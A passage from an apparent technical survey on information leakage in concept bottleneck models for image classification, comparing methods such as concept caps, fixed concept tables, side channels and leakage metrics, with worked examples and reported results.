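where $f(c)$ is the label predictor's output for the concept values $c$. This is a smooth function of the probabilities. With enough draws, the hard model computes its answer from the soft scores after all.

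The score of 0.9 in the example was chosen for convenience. A label predictor that fits each sample separately would learn a score of 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69, while one trained on the averaged answer, as in a Stochastic CBM, would learn a score of 1. The decisions are the same in each case because they depend only on which of the two mixed draws is more frequent.

Binary draws do help to keep joint training from producing such probabilities. Moving the concept scores from 1 down to 0.9 and 0.8 adds 0.33 nats of concept loss, while raising the average from 0.5 to 0.54 reduces the label loss by only 0.08. With $\lambda = 1$ this increases the total loss, whereas with soft scores the same trick reduces the label loss by more than ten times the concept loss it adds. Binary draws help less when more classes share the same concepts. If five classes all have the same five concepts, the model can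 lower a different concept to 0.625 for each class, so that a missing concept identifies the class. This adds 0.47 nats of concept loss, but it raises the averaged probability of the correct class from 0.2 to 0.5, which reduces the label loss by 0.92 nats. Every concept still rounds to its true value, and with enough draws label accuracy goes from 20% to nearly 100%. And if a concept predictor trained without labels happens to give cats and dogs different probabilities, as in the digit experiment of Mahinpei and colleagues, a label predictor trained on its samples can exploit the difference without adding any concept loss.

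If the label predictor trains on the true concepts instead, it receives (1, 1) for both cats and dogs, so it learns to output 0.5 for that input, and nothing in the data links fur without a tail to cats. Its response to the mixed draws depends on other animals in the dataset, or on chance if there are none, so it would favour the correct animal only by accident. Sampling with averaging can therefore still leak unless the label predictor trains on true concepts. Even then, the excess information remains in the probabilities, which still differ between cats and dogs, but the label predictor has had no opportunity to learn what the difference means.

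In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) removed most of the concepts from CUB and AwA2, then estimated the highest accuracy the remaining concepts allow by training a linear classifier on their true values. With 9 of AwA2's 85 concepts, this estimated ceiling was 76.2%. A hard CBM reached 68.2% and a Stochastic CBM 68.4%, while a CEM reached 91.9% and must have used information that the concepts lack. Marcou and colleagues call the two binary models "non-leaky" because of their design and computed no leakage score. The binary models' accuracy, about 8 points below the ceiling, is consistent with that description but doesn't establish it, since a model can lose accuracy through wrongly predicted concepts and regain some of it through leakage.

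On the other incomplete dataset, CUB with 22 of 112 concepts, a leak in any of these models would have gone unnoticed because none of them came near the estimated ceiling of 84.9%. The CEM and an unrestricted network that received the whole image both got only 64.8%.

Independent training can lower label accuracy, which helps explain why later designs dropped it. In the Stochastic CBM study, the autoregressive model had the lowest label accuracy of the five models compared on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, with 892 concepts labelled by CLIP, its accuracy fell over the first few corrections. Vandenhirtz and colleagues think the likely cause is that a label predictor trained on the dataset's concept values doesn't fit the concept predictor's noisy output. Joint training removes this mismatch because the label predictor learns from the predicted concepts, but that also allows it to learn a code.

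## Limiting which concepts each class can use

If a hard CBM's label predictor trains on true concept values, it cannot learn a code hidden in the concept scores. But it can still identify a class for reasons that have little to do with what the concepts mean, because a long enough pattern of 0s and 1s may be unique to that class.

Suppose a model sorts cats from dogs using 100 household objects as concepts, and each object appears in 60% of the cat photographs and 40% of the dog photographs. Classifying by a single object is 60% accurate, but if the objects appear independently of each other, classifying by the number of objects present is about 98% accurate. When the model detects every object correctly, $I(y;\hat c \mid c)$ and the CTL and ICL scores of Parisini and colleagues are all zero, even though the model explains "cat" with a list of household objects such as sofas and lamps.

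### How well random concepts classify

Mahinpei and colleagues used random planes drawn through images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 as concepts for telling odd digits from even ones. With hard concepts, accuracy was already 72.2% with five planes and barely changed between fifty and a hundred. With soft scores, it was still rising over that range.

The choice of planes probably explains the levelling off. Each pixel's coefficient was a random number between 0 and 1, so each plane mostly measured the total amount of ink in the image. A 0 or a 6 usually has more ink than a 1 or a 7, so even a meaningless concept was related to the label. But after a few thresholds on ink, another one adds little information.

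Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a more general result for soft scores. An image network turns a photograph into $d$ numerical features $z$, a concept layer computes $k$ scores $W_c z$, and a linear label predictor uses those scores. They filled $W_c$ with random numbers and asked how closely the label predictor could copy a linear classifier $w^\top z + b$ that uses the features directly. The expected squared error satisfies

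$$E(k) \le \begin{cases} \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w \rVert^2, & k < d \\ 0, & k \ge d \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. The $k$ random directions span part of the feature space, and on average that part contains a fraction $k/d$ of the squared length of $w$. Once there are as many concepts as features, the directions span the whole space and the label predictor can undo the random layer exactly. The bottleneck then filters out nothing, whatever names its concepts have. The proof needs unrounded scores, so it doesn't carry over to hard concepts.

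A trained concept layer has the same weakness if it is linear. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Label-free CBM, a widely copied design that takes its concept names from GPT-3 and learns to match CLIP's scores for them. Its output is $W_F W_c z$, where $W_F$ holds the label predictor's weights, and the two matrices multiply into one linear map of the features. Tapli and colleagues trained a linear CBM on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with two irrelevant concept sets, one of random strings such as "psybxtfoxqxlw" and one of words from Wikipedia's page on Roman law. Accuracy stayed above 85% with both.

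They fix this by putting a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, between two layers of the concept predictor, so that the matrices no longer collapse into one. With relevant concepts, this lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 from 88.0% to 82.3%. They recovered part of the loss, reaching about 85.5%, by also training the label predictor to imitate a linear classifier that uses the image features directly. The linear classifier reached 91.3%. On Places365, a scene dataset, the gap was wider, at 35.4% against 47.3%.

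The ReLU made the choice of concepts matter somewhat. Random strings now lower accuracy on ImageNet100 by roughly 25 points, but the model still reaches about 60%, where guessing would give 1%. This may be because the concept predictor is trained to reproduce similarities between each string and the image, computed by a pre-trained model that matches images with text. These similarities are projections of that model's representation of the image, so a concept predictor that fits them well will pass on much of the image's content, with or without a ReLU. Tapli and colleagues say that the models trained to imitate a classifier still need checking for leakage.

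They also propose screening a concept set before training. For each image, the method keeps the 100 concepts most similar to it, converts their similarity scores to probabilities and computes the entropy, which is low if a few concepts stand out and close to its maximum of $\ln 100 \approx 4.61$ if none do. With SAIL as the image–text model, GPT-3's concepts for ImageNet100 scored 3.66, the Roman law terms 4.50 and the random strings 4.57. The results with CLIP contradict Tapli and colleagues' conclusion that the measure works across image–text models. On ImageNet100, the relevant concepts scored 4.479 and the Roman law terms 4.480. On CUB, the Roman law terms scored better than the human-annotated bird traits, with 4.422 against 4.456.

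### Capping the number of concepts per class

Srivastava and colleagues limit how many concepts the label predictor can use for each class. They divide the number of nonzero entries in its weight matrix, written $\lVert W_F \rVert_0$, by the number of classes $C$, and call the result the number of effective concepts (NEC):

$$\mathrm{NEC} = \frac{\lVert W_F \rVert_0}{C}$$

To reach a given NEC, they train the label predictor with a weight penalty at 50 strengths and keep the version whose NEC is closest to the target. They then delete the smallest weights until the NEC matches exactly. They recommend an average of five concepts per class, which is few enough for a person to read.

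Without a cap on the number of concepts per class, showing users only the top few can mislead them, because a prediction may depend mostly on the others. Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each class in uncapped models trained on CUB. This changed 49% of predictions for Label-free CBM and 81% for LaBo, which selects its concepts from a large pool of sentences written by GPT-3.

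To test whether capping the number of effective concepts (NEC) also controls leakage, "VLG-CBM: Training Concept Bottleneck Models with Vision-Language Guidance" compares models, including its own VLG-CBM, at NEC = 5 with a concept layer of random weights.

| Dataset and image network | Random concepts (%) | Label-free CBM (%) | VLG-CBM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.55 | 84.05 | 88.55 |
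| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.52 | 56.52 | 65.73 |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.37 | 31.35 | 60.38 |
| CUB, ResNet-18 trained on CUB | 68.91 | 53.51 | 75.79 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.49 | 60.30 | 73.15 |

On CIFAR-10, the random layer came close to the best achievable accuracy when the cap was loose, but dropped to 67.55% at five concepts per class. Srivastava and colleagues take drops like this as a sign that the cap controls leakage, but the fourth row doesn't fit that reading. With five random scores per species, the classifier identified the bird 68.91% of the time, 15 points better than Label-free CBM with its named concepts and only 7 points worse than VLG-CBM. This is probably because ResNet-18 had already learned to tell the 200 species apart, so almost any mixture of its features still separates many of them.

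The cap is also looser than it sounds because it applies to each class separately, while a prediction compares the totals of all the classes. With 200 species and five concepts each, the label predictor has 1,000 connections, enough to use all 512 random scores in that test. Because NEC is an average, some classes use more than five concepts.

Nor does the cap limit what a single score can carry. Suppose each class uses only one concept, the same one for all of them, and let $s$ be the logit for "black wings". Give class $j$ the weight $2j$ and the bias $-j^2$. Its output is then

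$$2js - j^2 = s^2 - (s - j)^2,$$

which is highest for the class whose number is closest to $s$. If the concept predictor gives crows a logit of 3 and ravens a logit of 4, the label predictor can tell them apart, although both birds have black wings and both scores, as probabilities, exceed 95%. The same scheme works for any number of classes, with an NEC of 1. So a cap makes explanations short and limits how many scores each class can draw on, but it doesn't clean the scores that remain.

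Joint training could find such a code. VLG-CBM avoids that risk by training its concept layer first, without a label loss, but the class labels still enter through the concept annotations. A language model lists candidate concepts for each class, and the object detector Grounding DINO searches each training photograph only for the concepts listed for its class. All other concepts get a 0. If "grey wings" is on the list for one species but not for another, the second species is labeled as lacking grey wings even in photographs that show them. The concept layer therefore partly learns which species' list applies. As with CUB's majority-vote annotations, this makes high accuracy at NEC = 5 weak evidence that the scores describe the photograph. Measured against CUB's own concept labels, the detector found 97% of the concepts present, and about 72% of its detections were correct.

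The accuracy loss is small. On CUB, VLG-CBM scored 75.79% at NEC = 5, against 76.70% for the ordinary network. Its average over caps from 5 to 30 was only 0.03 points higher than its score at NEC = 5. Capping other models did not make their explanations true. A capped LaBo partly based its label for a photograph on a bird call, a "series of high, thin 'peeps'".

### A fixed table of concepts and classes

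*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) introduces SupCBM, which replaces the trained label predictor with a table fixed in advance. The table lists which concepts count towards which class.

GPT-4 writes the concepts in two levels. For each class, it names five visible parts, such as "beak", and then gives six descriptions of each, such as "pointed". This makes 30 concepts per class. The table $\mathcal{I}$ has a 1 where a concept belongs to a class and a 0 elsewhere. The score for class $j$ is the sum of the probabilities $c_i$ of its concepts:

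$$l_j = \sum_i c_i\, \mathcal{I}_{i,j}$$

Only the concept layer needs training. For each photograph, CLIP ranks the true class's six descriptions of each part, and the top two for each part count as present, which gives ten positive concepts per photograph. The loss weights the concept error by 0.7 and the label error by 0.3.

Sun and colleagues argue that this design eliminates leakage. Let $A$ be the concepts that only class $a$ has and $B$ those that only class $b$ has. The shared concepts add the same amount to both totals, so

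$$l_a - l_b = \sum_{i \in A} c_i - \sum_{i \in B} c_i.$$

The model can no longer use small differences in shared concepts, such as the fur and tail scores of cats and dogs, to separate the two classes. If $A$ is empty, class $a$ can at best tie with class $b$. This restriction blocks the code described by Havasi and colleagues, while capping the number of concepts does not.

But the argument assumes that the scores in $A$ and $B$ reflect only their own concepts, and SupCBM's training undermines that assumption. Suppose "whiskers" is a part listed only for cats. Each cat photograph then gets two positive descriptions of whiskers, even if the cat faces away from the camera. The label loss also trains the concept layer to raise the whisker scores whenever anything else in the picture suggests a cat. A user could then see a score of 0.9 for "long whiskers" on a photograph that shows none. The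 scores are also probabilities, so the label depends on soft concepts despite the paper's title.

SupCBM loses almost no accuracy, as one would expect if its concept layer works as an ordinary classifier. It reached 85.98% on CUB and 70.11% on CIFAR-100, compared with 86.41% and 70.10% for a classifier using the image features directly. LaBo scored 83.82% and 69.10%.

To test for leakage, Sun and colleagues removed concepts from trained models in order of importance, on CIFAR-100 and on a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, and treated a faster drop in accuracy as a sign of less leakage. A linear model with random concepts still had about 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and about 90% on the flowers after losing the top 10% of its concepts. SupCBM's accuracy fell fastest, followed by that of a version with a trained layer in place of the table, and then LaBo's. This shows that SupCBM's decisions rest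 on fewer concepts, but not necessarily that it leaks less, because a class with 30 concepts runs out of them sooner than one connected to thousands, whether or not the concept scores leak. Srivastava and colleagues make a related objection, that a cap on effective concepts can by itself control the result of this test.

### Keeping the strongest concepts in each image

A cap can also apply to each image instead of each class. In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) keep only the $k$ highest concept scores for an image and set the rest to zero. They tested this on gender bias, which reveals leakage because few of their concepts relate to gender.

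The experiments used 20,792 photographs from ImSitu, showing people doing 200 activities such as frying or pedalling. The model was a modified Label-free CBM with up to 1,976 concepts from GPT-3. For one photograph of frying, 332 concepts contributed to the prediction. The strongest made sense ("a stove", "a kitchen"), but the weakest 307 together contributed about as much as the top eight. With only the top 25 contributions, the model predicted "cooking" instead.

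*Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018) introduced the measure of bias. The measure compares how accurately a classifier can predict a person's gender from the model's predicted activity and from the true activity. Random errors are first added to the true activities to make them as inaccurate as the model's predictions. The difference in accuracy, called bias amplification, measures the extra gender information in the model's predictions.

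| Model | Activity right (%) | Bias amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on CLIP features, no concepts | 44.10 | 8.68 |
| CBM with sparse label predictor | 41.51 | 8.19 |
| CBM with top-$k$ filter | 43.35 | 7.84 |
| CBM with top-$k$ filter and adversarial training | 42.69 | 6.29 |

In adversarial training, a second network learns to predict gender from the model's output, and the model learns to make that prediction fail. Unlike the filter, this requires gender labels. Tong and colleagues report that the filter and adversarial training together reduce bias by 2.39 points, or 28%, compared with the classifier without concepts. The filter accounts for 0.84 points and adversarial training for 1.55.

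The filter uses concepts more efficiently than sparse weights do. With $k = 30$, accuracy was 37.5%, compared with about 12% for a sparse model that used 31 concepts on average. But the filtered model in the table must keep more than 30 concepts per image to reach 43.35%, and Tong and colleagues say that leakage remains. The choice of which concepts to keep can also carry information about the class. There are about $2^{190}$ ways to choose 30 concepts out of 1,000, so the choice can encode about 190 bits, while identifying one of 200 activities takes fewer than 8.

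Tong and colleagues tried deleting the biased concepts. They trained the CBM to predict gender and looked at which concepts it relied on. These included "a necktie" and "a blouse", but also "clay", "a mat" and "a goal". Removing biased concepts and retraining the model did not reduce its bias. Tong and colleagues suspect that the new model drew the same gender information from the remaining concepts, which would mean that the leakage had moved within the bottleneck. They got a small gain only when they kept the original model and set the biased concepts' scores to zero at test time. This reduced bias amplification by 0.5 points for the concepts found by the gender predictor and by 0.3 for 46 concepts that a language model had rated as biased, but lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points.

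### Measuring what irrelevant concepts contribute

Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025), in *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage by a model's decisions instead of its scores, so a model leaks when relevant information does not support its decisions. They quantify this with Irrelevant Concept Contribution (ICC). They call ICC the first metric to measure leakage in CBMs directly, although Makonnen and colleagues had published their own metric six months earlier.

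ICC addresses the case that CTL and ICL miss, in which the model reports every sofa and lamp correctly but then uses them to recognise a cat. Schoen and colleagues compared several kinds of bottleneck, training and decision process, and recommend letting a class use only relevant concepts, and only as evidence in its favour. They report state-of-the-art accuracy on commonly used datasets under this rule. The rule would also exclude explanations by absence, such as "not a red crest on the head". By Srivastava and colleagues' count, these made up 23% of the top-five reasons in Label-free CBM's explanations on CUB and 0.56% of those in VLG-CBM's.

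However, relevance depends on the concept's name. "Black wings" is relevant to a crow, so its contribution passes the test even if the beak's shape raised the score.

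## Side channels for information outside the named concepts

An incomplete concept set puts a ceiling on the accuracy of any model that doesn't leak. A side channel gives the missing information a path of its own. The label predictor $f$ receives the concept scores $\hat c$ as before, together with extra values $\psi(x)$ that the model computes from the input $x$ and that have no names:

$$\hat y = f(\hat c, \psi(x))$$

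The hope is that a model with this second path has less reason to hide anything in its concept scores.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) suggested a side channel for incomplete concept sets and named its main drawback, which is that correcting a concept may not change the prediction. For example, if a radiologist tells a model that grades arthritis from knee X-rays that an apparent bone spur is an artefact, the grade may stay the same because the side channel may hold its own evidence of a spur. Espinosa Zarlenga similarly notes that leakage can occur because nothing constrains $\psi(x)$, so it can carry information about the named concepts as well as the label.

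### Unnamed units in the concept layer

The simplest version, the Hybrid CBM, adds a few unnamed, unannotated units to the concept layer. These units can learn only from the label loss, so the whole model has to train jointly, which encourages leakage.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested a free unit on their two-out-of-three task, where the model has names for only two of the three concepts that decide the label. Without the free unit, each named unit predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding it lowered the AUCs to 0.68 and 0.69. A model with names for all three concepts had AUCs of 0.64 and 0.66, so the free unit removed more than half of the excess over that baseline.

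It is harder to tell what the free unit itself learned. Its AUC for the missing concept was 0.4 ± 0.4, and it may have learned that concept more often than the average implies. A unit with an AUC of 0 ranks every example in exactly the wrong order, which is as informative as an AUC of 1, and nothing pushes an unnamed unit toward one direction over the other. A spread of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 suggests that many runs landed near 0 or 1. Mahinpei and colleagues instead read the result as a failure to align with the missing concept consistently. The unit's AUCs for the two named concepts also varied widely between runs (0.5 ± 0.2 and 0.5 ± 0.3), so in some runs it partly copied concepts that the model already had.

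Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, use many more unnamed units and compute the label as a weighted sum:

$$f(x) = \theta(x)^\top c(x)$$

For CUB, $c(x)$ holds 112 named and 144 unnamed scores, and for each image the model keeps only the half of the unnamed scores with the highest values. A separate network computes the weights $\theta(x)$ for each image. Sawada and Nakamura add two terms to the usual label and concept losses. The first keeps the weights stable when the concepts change slightly. The second trains a small network to tell whether a set of unnamed scores and a set of image features come from the same photograph, which pushes the unnamed scores to retain information about the image.

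This model misclassified 17.7% of the CUB photographs, against 19.9% for an ordinary joint CBM. The unrestricted network that Koh and colleagues trained on the same data had an error of 17.5%, so the channel removed almost all of the joint CBM's extra error. With only 16 unnamed units, the error was 18.3%. CUB's 112 concepts determine the species, so no concept was missing, and the unnamed units probably made up for named concepts that the model had predicted wrongly.

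Sawada and Nakamura also replaced randomly chosen named concepts with unnamed units, keeping the total at 112. As they removed more concepts, the ordinary CBM lost much of its accuracy, while their model lost little. But the correlation between each true concept and its best-matching unit fell about as fast in their model as in the ordinary one. So the unnamed units made up for the deleted concepts in predicting the label without relearning them. On a dataset of driving scenes, one unnamed unit responded to traffic signs, signals and the cars ahead, all together.

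The weights form a second side channel, because they too depend on the image. Suppose every cat and dog in a dataset has fur, and the model correctly scores "fur" as 1 for all of them. If $\theta(x)$ gives fur a weight of +5 in cat photographs and −5 in dog photographs, the weighted sum separates the animals perfectly. The concept score contains no excess information, and a user who confirms that the animal has fur does not change the prediction. Sawada and Nakamura did not test interventions.

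### A residual fitted to a finished model

Post-hoc CBMs start from a network already trained on the task or a related one. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) describes how to convert this network into a CBM in four steps.

1. For each concept, fit a linear classifier that separates the network's features for 50 images with the concept from its features for 50 images without it. The direction of this classifier becomes the concept's vector. Where nobody has labelled images, CLIP's encoding of the concept's name can serve instead.
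2. Score each image on each concept by projecting its features $z$ onto the concept's vector.
3. Train a sparse linear label predictor $g$ on these scores.
4. Freeze everything so far, and train a linear residual $r$ on the features to correct the remaining errors.

The final output is $g(s) + r(z)$, where $s$ stands for the concept scores. Because $r$ is trained last and $g$ never adapts to it, deleting $r$ leaves exactly the concept-only model.

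| Dataset (measure) | Original network | Concepts only | Concepts and residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (accuracy) | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100 (accuracy) | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| CUB (accuracy) | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| HAM10000, skin lesions (AUC) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC, skin lesions (AUC) | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

On CIFAR-100, the residual adds 16 points of accuracy, so it must change the label of at least 16% of the images. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared predictions with and without the residual and found that it changes the label when the concept-only model is wrong and does not change confident predictions. They warn that the residual may dominate when the concepts are insufficient, and suggest that future work explicitly limit it.

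The algebra shows how little stands in its way. The concept scores are linear in the features, so $s = Cz$ for some matrix $C$, and with $W$ for the label predictor's weights and $W_r$ for the residual's, the output is

$$W C z + W_r z = (WC + W_r)\,z,$$

leaving out the constants. Whatever $W$ and $C$ are, $W_r$ can turn the sum into any linear classifier on the features. A residual trained to its optimum with no penalty would therefore give the same predictions whether the concepts were bird traits or random strings. High accuracy with the residual in place tells us nothing about the concepts.

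An intervention still changes the output, because the residual doesn't depend on the concept scores and so stays the same after a correction. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) adds such a residual to post-hoc CBMs on datasets where interventions had worked poorly. Average predictive performance improved slightly, but label accuracy rose no faster with each correction than it had without the residual.

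Deleting the residual doesn't guarantee a leak-free model either, because the concept scores are unrounded projections. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reaches the same theoretical conclusion about random concepts in post-hoc CBMs as Srivastava and colleagues did for concept layers in general.

### Havasi and colleagues' binary latent concepts

Havasi and colleagues add a side channel to their hard CBM, the model that samples 0s and 1s and trains its label predictor on true concepts. Their channel consists of $L$ latent concepts $z$, which are also binary and which the model samples from the image in the same way. Training maximises

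$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log p_\theta(c \mid x) + \log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\theta(z \mid x)}\big[p_\phi(y \mid c, z)\big]\Big]$$

over the training examples. The first term rewards the concept predictor for giving a high probability to the true concepts $c$. The second rewards the label predictor for finding the label $y$ from the true concepts together with latents drawn from the image, and it also teaches the network which latents to produce.

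As in Stochastic CBMs, the binary draws block the gradient of the label loss. Instead of a smooth approximation, Havasi and colleagues use the REINFORCE estimator, which rests on the identity

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[p_\phi(y \mid c, z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[p_\phi(y \mid c, z)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z \mid x)\big].$$

Computing the right-hand side doesn't require a gradient through the sampling step. The model samples latents, computes the probability of the correct label given each sample, and raises each sample's probability in proportion to the result.

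A made-up case with one latent shows that this works. The latent is 1 with probability 0.5, and the correct label has a probability of 0.8 when the latent is 1 and 0.3 when it is 0. Raising the latent's logit increases the average probability of the correct label at a rate of $0.5 \times 0.5 \times (0.8 - 0.3) = 0.125$. Under REINFORCE, a draw of 1 contributes $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$ and a draw of 0 contributes $0.3 \times (-0.5) = -0.15$. Their average matches the exact rate of 0.125, but neither draw alone is close to it. The noise grows with many latents, because a single number for the label is used to assign credit to all of them at once. Havasi and colleagues chose the estimator because it is unbiased and works well when there are few latents.

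### Averaging the channel out

At test time, the user can choose whether to use the side channel. If they do, the model samples both concepts and latents given the image and averages the label predictions. Havasi and colleagues recommend this when accuracy matters most and a partial explanation is enough.

When the named concepts must explain the whole prediction, the model cannot use latents from the image. The label predictor still needs latent values as input, so the model draws them from $p(z \mid c)$, the distribution of the latents given the concepts. Estimating this distribution by averaging over the latents of every training example with the same concept values would require going through the whole dataset for each prediction. Havasi and colleagues instead train the amortisation network, a small network with one hidden layer, to predict the latents directly from the concepts. Training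 it takes 10 to 20 passes through the data.

In the cat and dog example, suppose a single latent is 1 for cats and 0 for dogs. With the channel, the label predictor classifies every animal correctly. Without it, the amortisation network receives only "fur" and "tail", which are both 1 for every animal, so it can only predict that the latent is 1 with probability 0.5. The averaged prediction is then 0.5, because the two concepts don't distinguish cats from dogs.

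The same device yields a measure of how much the named concepts lack. Havasi and colleagues define the completeness score as

$$\mathcal{C} = \frac{I(y;c)}{I(y;c,x)},$$

the information that the concepts carry about the label, divided by the information that the concepts and the input carry together. It is 1 when the input adds nothing to the concepts and 0 when the concepts reveal nothing. For CIFAR-100 with superclasses as concepts, it is 4.32 bits out of 6.64, or 0.65, if the photograph determines the class.

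They estimate the numerator as the entropy of the label minus the model's average log loss with the channel averaged out, and the denominator as the same difference with the channel in use. An imperfect label predictor can make both estimates too low, so the ratio can be too high or too low. If the CIFAR-100 model extracted all 4.32 bits from the superclasses but only 5 bits from the superclasses and latents together, its score would be 0.86 instead of 0.65, and the concept set would look more complete than it is.

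### Training with some of the concepts missing

To create incomplete concept sets, Havasi and colleagues trained models on only some of the concept groups. On MIMIC-III, each group belongs to one of five vital signs, such as temperature or heart rate. On CUB, each group contains related traits, such as the possible wing colours. The models had 20 latents on MIMIC-III and 100 on CUB, and using more brought no significant improvement. All the hard models used the autoregressive concept predictor, so the differences between them come from the missing concepts.

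When it used the channel, the hard model matched the label accuracy of the soft joint CBM trained on the same reduced set. Its accuracy matched that of the hard model without a channel once the channel was averaged out. Havasi and colleagues conclude that the channel carries "precisely the information that is not present in the concepts", which is what the soft joint model had leaked.

The experiment locates the excess information by blocking one path at a time. The information stays in the model but moves, by design, from the concept scores to the latents, where a user can measure its contribution and switch it off. In a soft joint CBM, a user can't switch it off separately because the same number encodes both the concept and the excess information.

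The word "precisely" is too strong, though. Two models with equal accuracy can use different information, and 100 binary latents can hold far more than the task needs. Identifying one of 200 species takes about 7.6 bits, so eight latents could encode the species. The training objective doesn't prevent the other 92 from copying the named concepts.

Neither of the two tests would detect such copying. If a latent duplicates "black wings", the amortisation network can predict it perfectly from "black wings". Averaging out the channel then changes neither the latent nor the accuracy, and the completeness score stays the same. Havasi and colleagues say that the latents may match understandable concepts, which can then join the named set, or may have no clear meaning. They don't report what the latents in their experiments encoded.

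The completeness score rose towards 1 as they restored concept groups. On CUB it reached 1 while the label accuracy available from the true concepts was still rising. They attribute this to concepts that help identify a species but don't show in the photograph, such as the colour of a hidden belly. The estimated score also depends on what the network extracts, so a value of 1 may mean only that the latents captured no additional information.

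The channel slows training on small models. One epoch on MIMIC-III took 309 seconds with it and 173 without, while on CUB the difference was negligible.

### Interventions with an open channel

Koh and colleagues worried that a channel might encode the concept that a user is correcting. Havasi and colleagues describe the worry as a channel that encodes the label and so makes interventions ineffective, and they report that this didn't happen. On MIMIC-III, models trained on any subset of the concept groups responded to corrections exactly as well as a hard CBM trained on all of them. On CUB, corrections helped less with only one or two concept groups, but the gap closed quickly as groups were added. The problem should appear first in models with so few named concepts, because they rely on the channel for most of their information about the label.

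Training the label predictor on true concepts probably explains much of this success. The named concepts are always correct during training, so a latent that copies "black wings" can at best match the accuracy of the named concept. When the two disagree, the label predictor learns to follow the named concept.

This protection depends on disagreements occurring in training. Suppose the latents encode the species and are almost never wrong on the training photographs. At test time, the model mistakes a crow for a cardinal, so the latents indicate "cardinal" and the concept predictor outputs no black wings. When a user corrects the wings, the label predictor receives black wings together with latents for a cardinal. This combination almost never occurred in training, and the training data don't determine the label predictor's output. Havasi and colleagues measured average accuracy after true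 corrections, which would reflect such cases only as often as they occur in the test set. They didn't test the radiologist's other question, whether the label changes as it should when someone sets a concept to a value the image doesn't support.

Sun and colleagues later wrote that side channels sacrifice both interpretability and the ability to intervene. They cite Havasi and colleagues for this claim, although Havasi and colleagues concluded that the side channel is fully compatible with interventions.

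### Measuring how much a model relies on its channel

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, treat all these designs as versions of one model. A concept predictor supplies $p(c \mid x)$, a channel supplies $p(z \mid x)$, and the label predictor combines them:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c,z} p(c \mid x)\,p(z \mid x)\,p(y \mid c, z)$$

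The Hybrid CBM, Sawada and Nakamura's model and the post-hoc residual all fit this formula. So does the concept embedding model, whose channel is a pair of vectors for each concept. Two other models use logical rules as the channel. Deep Concept Reasoner generates a rule for each image, such as "whiskers and tail imply cat", and applies it to the concepts. Concept Memory Reasoner uses the image to pick one rule from a learned list. The rules are easy to read, but users can't see why the neural network chose them.

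To switch off any such channel, Debot and Marra replace $p(z \mid x)$ with a distribution $p(z)$ that doesn't depend on the image. They call the result the bottleneck mode. Their Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the model gives the same label in both modes:

$$\mathrm{SIS} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbb{1}[\,y_x = \bar y_x\,]\big]$$

Here $y_x$ is the label with the channel and $\bar y_x$ is the label without it. They suggest using a standard inequality to bound the error of an estimate from $n$ test inputs. Their example is a score of 60% on 1,000 inputs with a 95% interval from 58% to 62%, which is too narrow. Setting the bound $2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$ to 0.05 with $n = 1{,}000$ gives $\epsilon \approx 0.043$, so the interval should run from about 56% to 64%.

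SIS and the completeness score treat concept information copied into the latents differently. For the completeness score, Havasi and colleagues fill in the latents from the concepts, whereas for SIS, Debot and Marra fill them in without using the concepts. The made-up model below has one concept, "black wings", one latent and two equally common labels.

| What determines the predicted label | Completeness score | SIS |
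|---|---|---|
| The named concept | 1 | 100% |
| A latent that copies the named concept | 1 | 50% |
| A latent that carries the label, which the concept doesn't reveal | 0 | 50% |

In the second row, the label predictor ignores the named concept, so correcting the concept has no effect. The completeness score is still perfect because the latent contains nothing that the concept lacks. SIS detects the problem but can't distinguish this model from the one in the third row, whose channel carries information from outside the concepts. The two scores therefore measure different things, and SIS alone doesn't measure leakage.

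SIS can be low even when the concept set is complete, if the label predictor is simple. Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is true. A linear label predictor cannot compute this from the concepts. A side channel can supply one neuron for "the first without the second" and another for "the second without the first", and the predictor can add them to get the answer. The channel then carries only combinations of named concepts, yet closing it changes the predicted label on many inputs.

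A high SIS can also be misleading. If 80% of the inputs have the same label and the bottleneck mode always predicts that label, an accurate model gets an SIS of about 80% even though its concepts contribute nothing. Debot and Marra switched to stricter versions of accuracy and SIS on one dataset because its labels were imbalanced in this way.

### A penalty on using the channel

Since both modes produce a probability for each label, training can push them together. Debot and Marra maximise

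$$\sum_{(x,c,y)} \Big(\log p(y \mid c, x) + \alpha \log p(c \mid x) - \beta\,\mathrm{DIV}\big(p(y \mid c, x)\,\|\,p(\bar y \mid c, x)\big)\Big),$$

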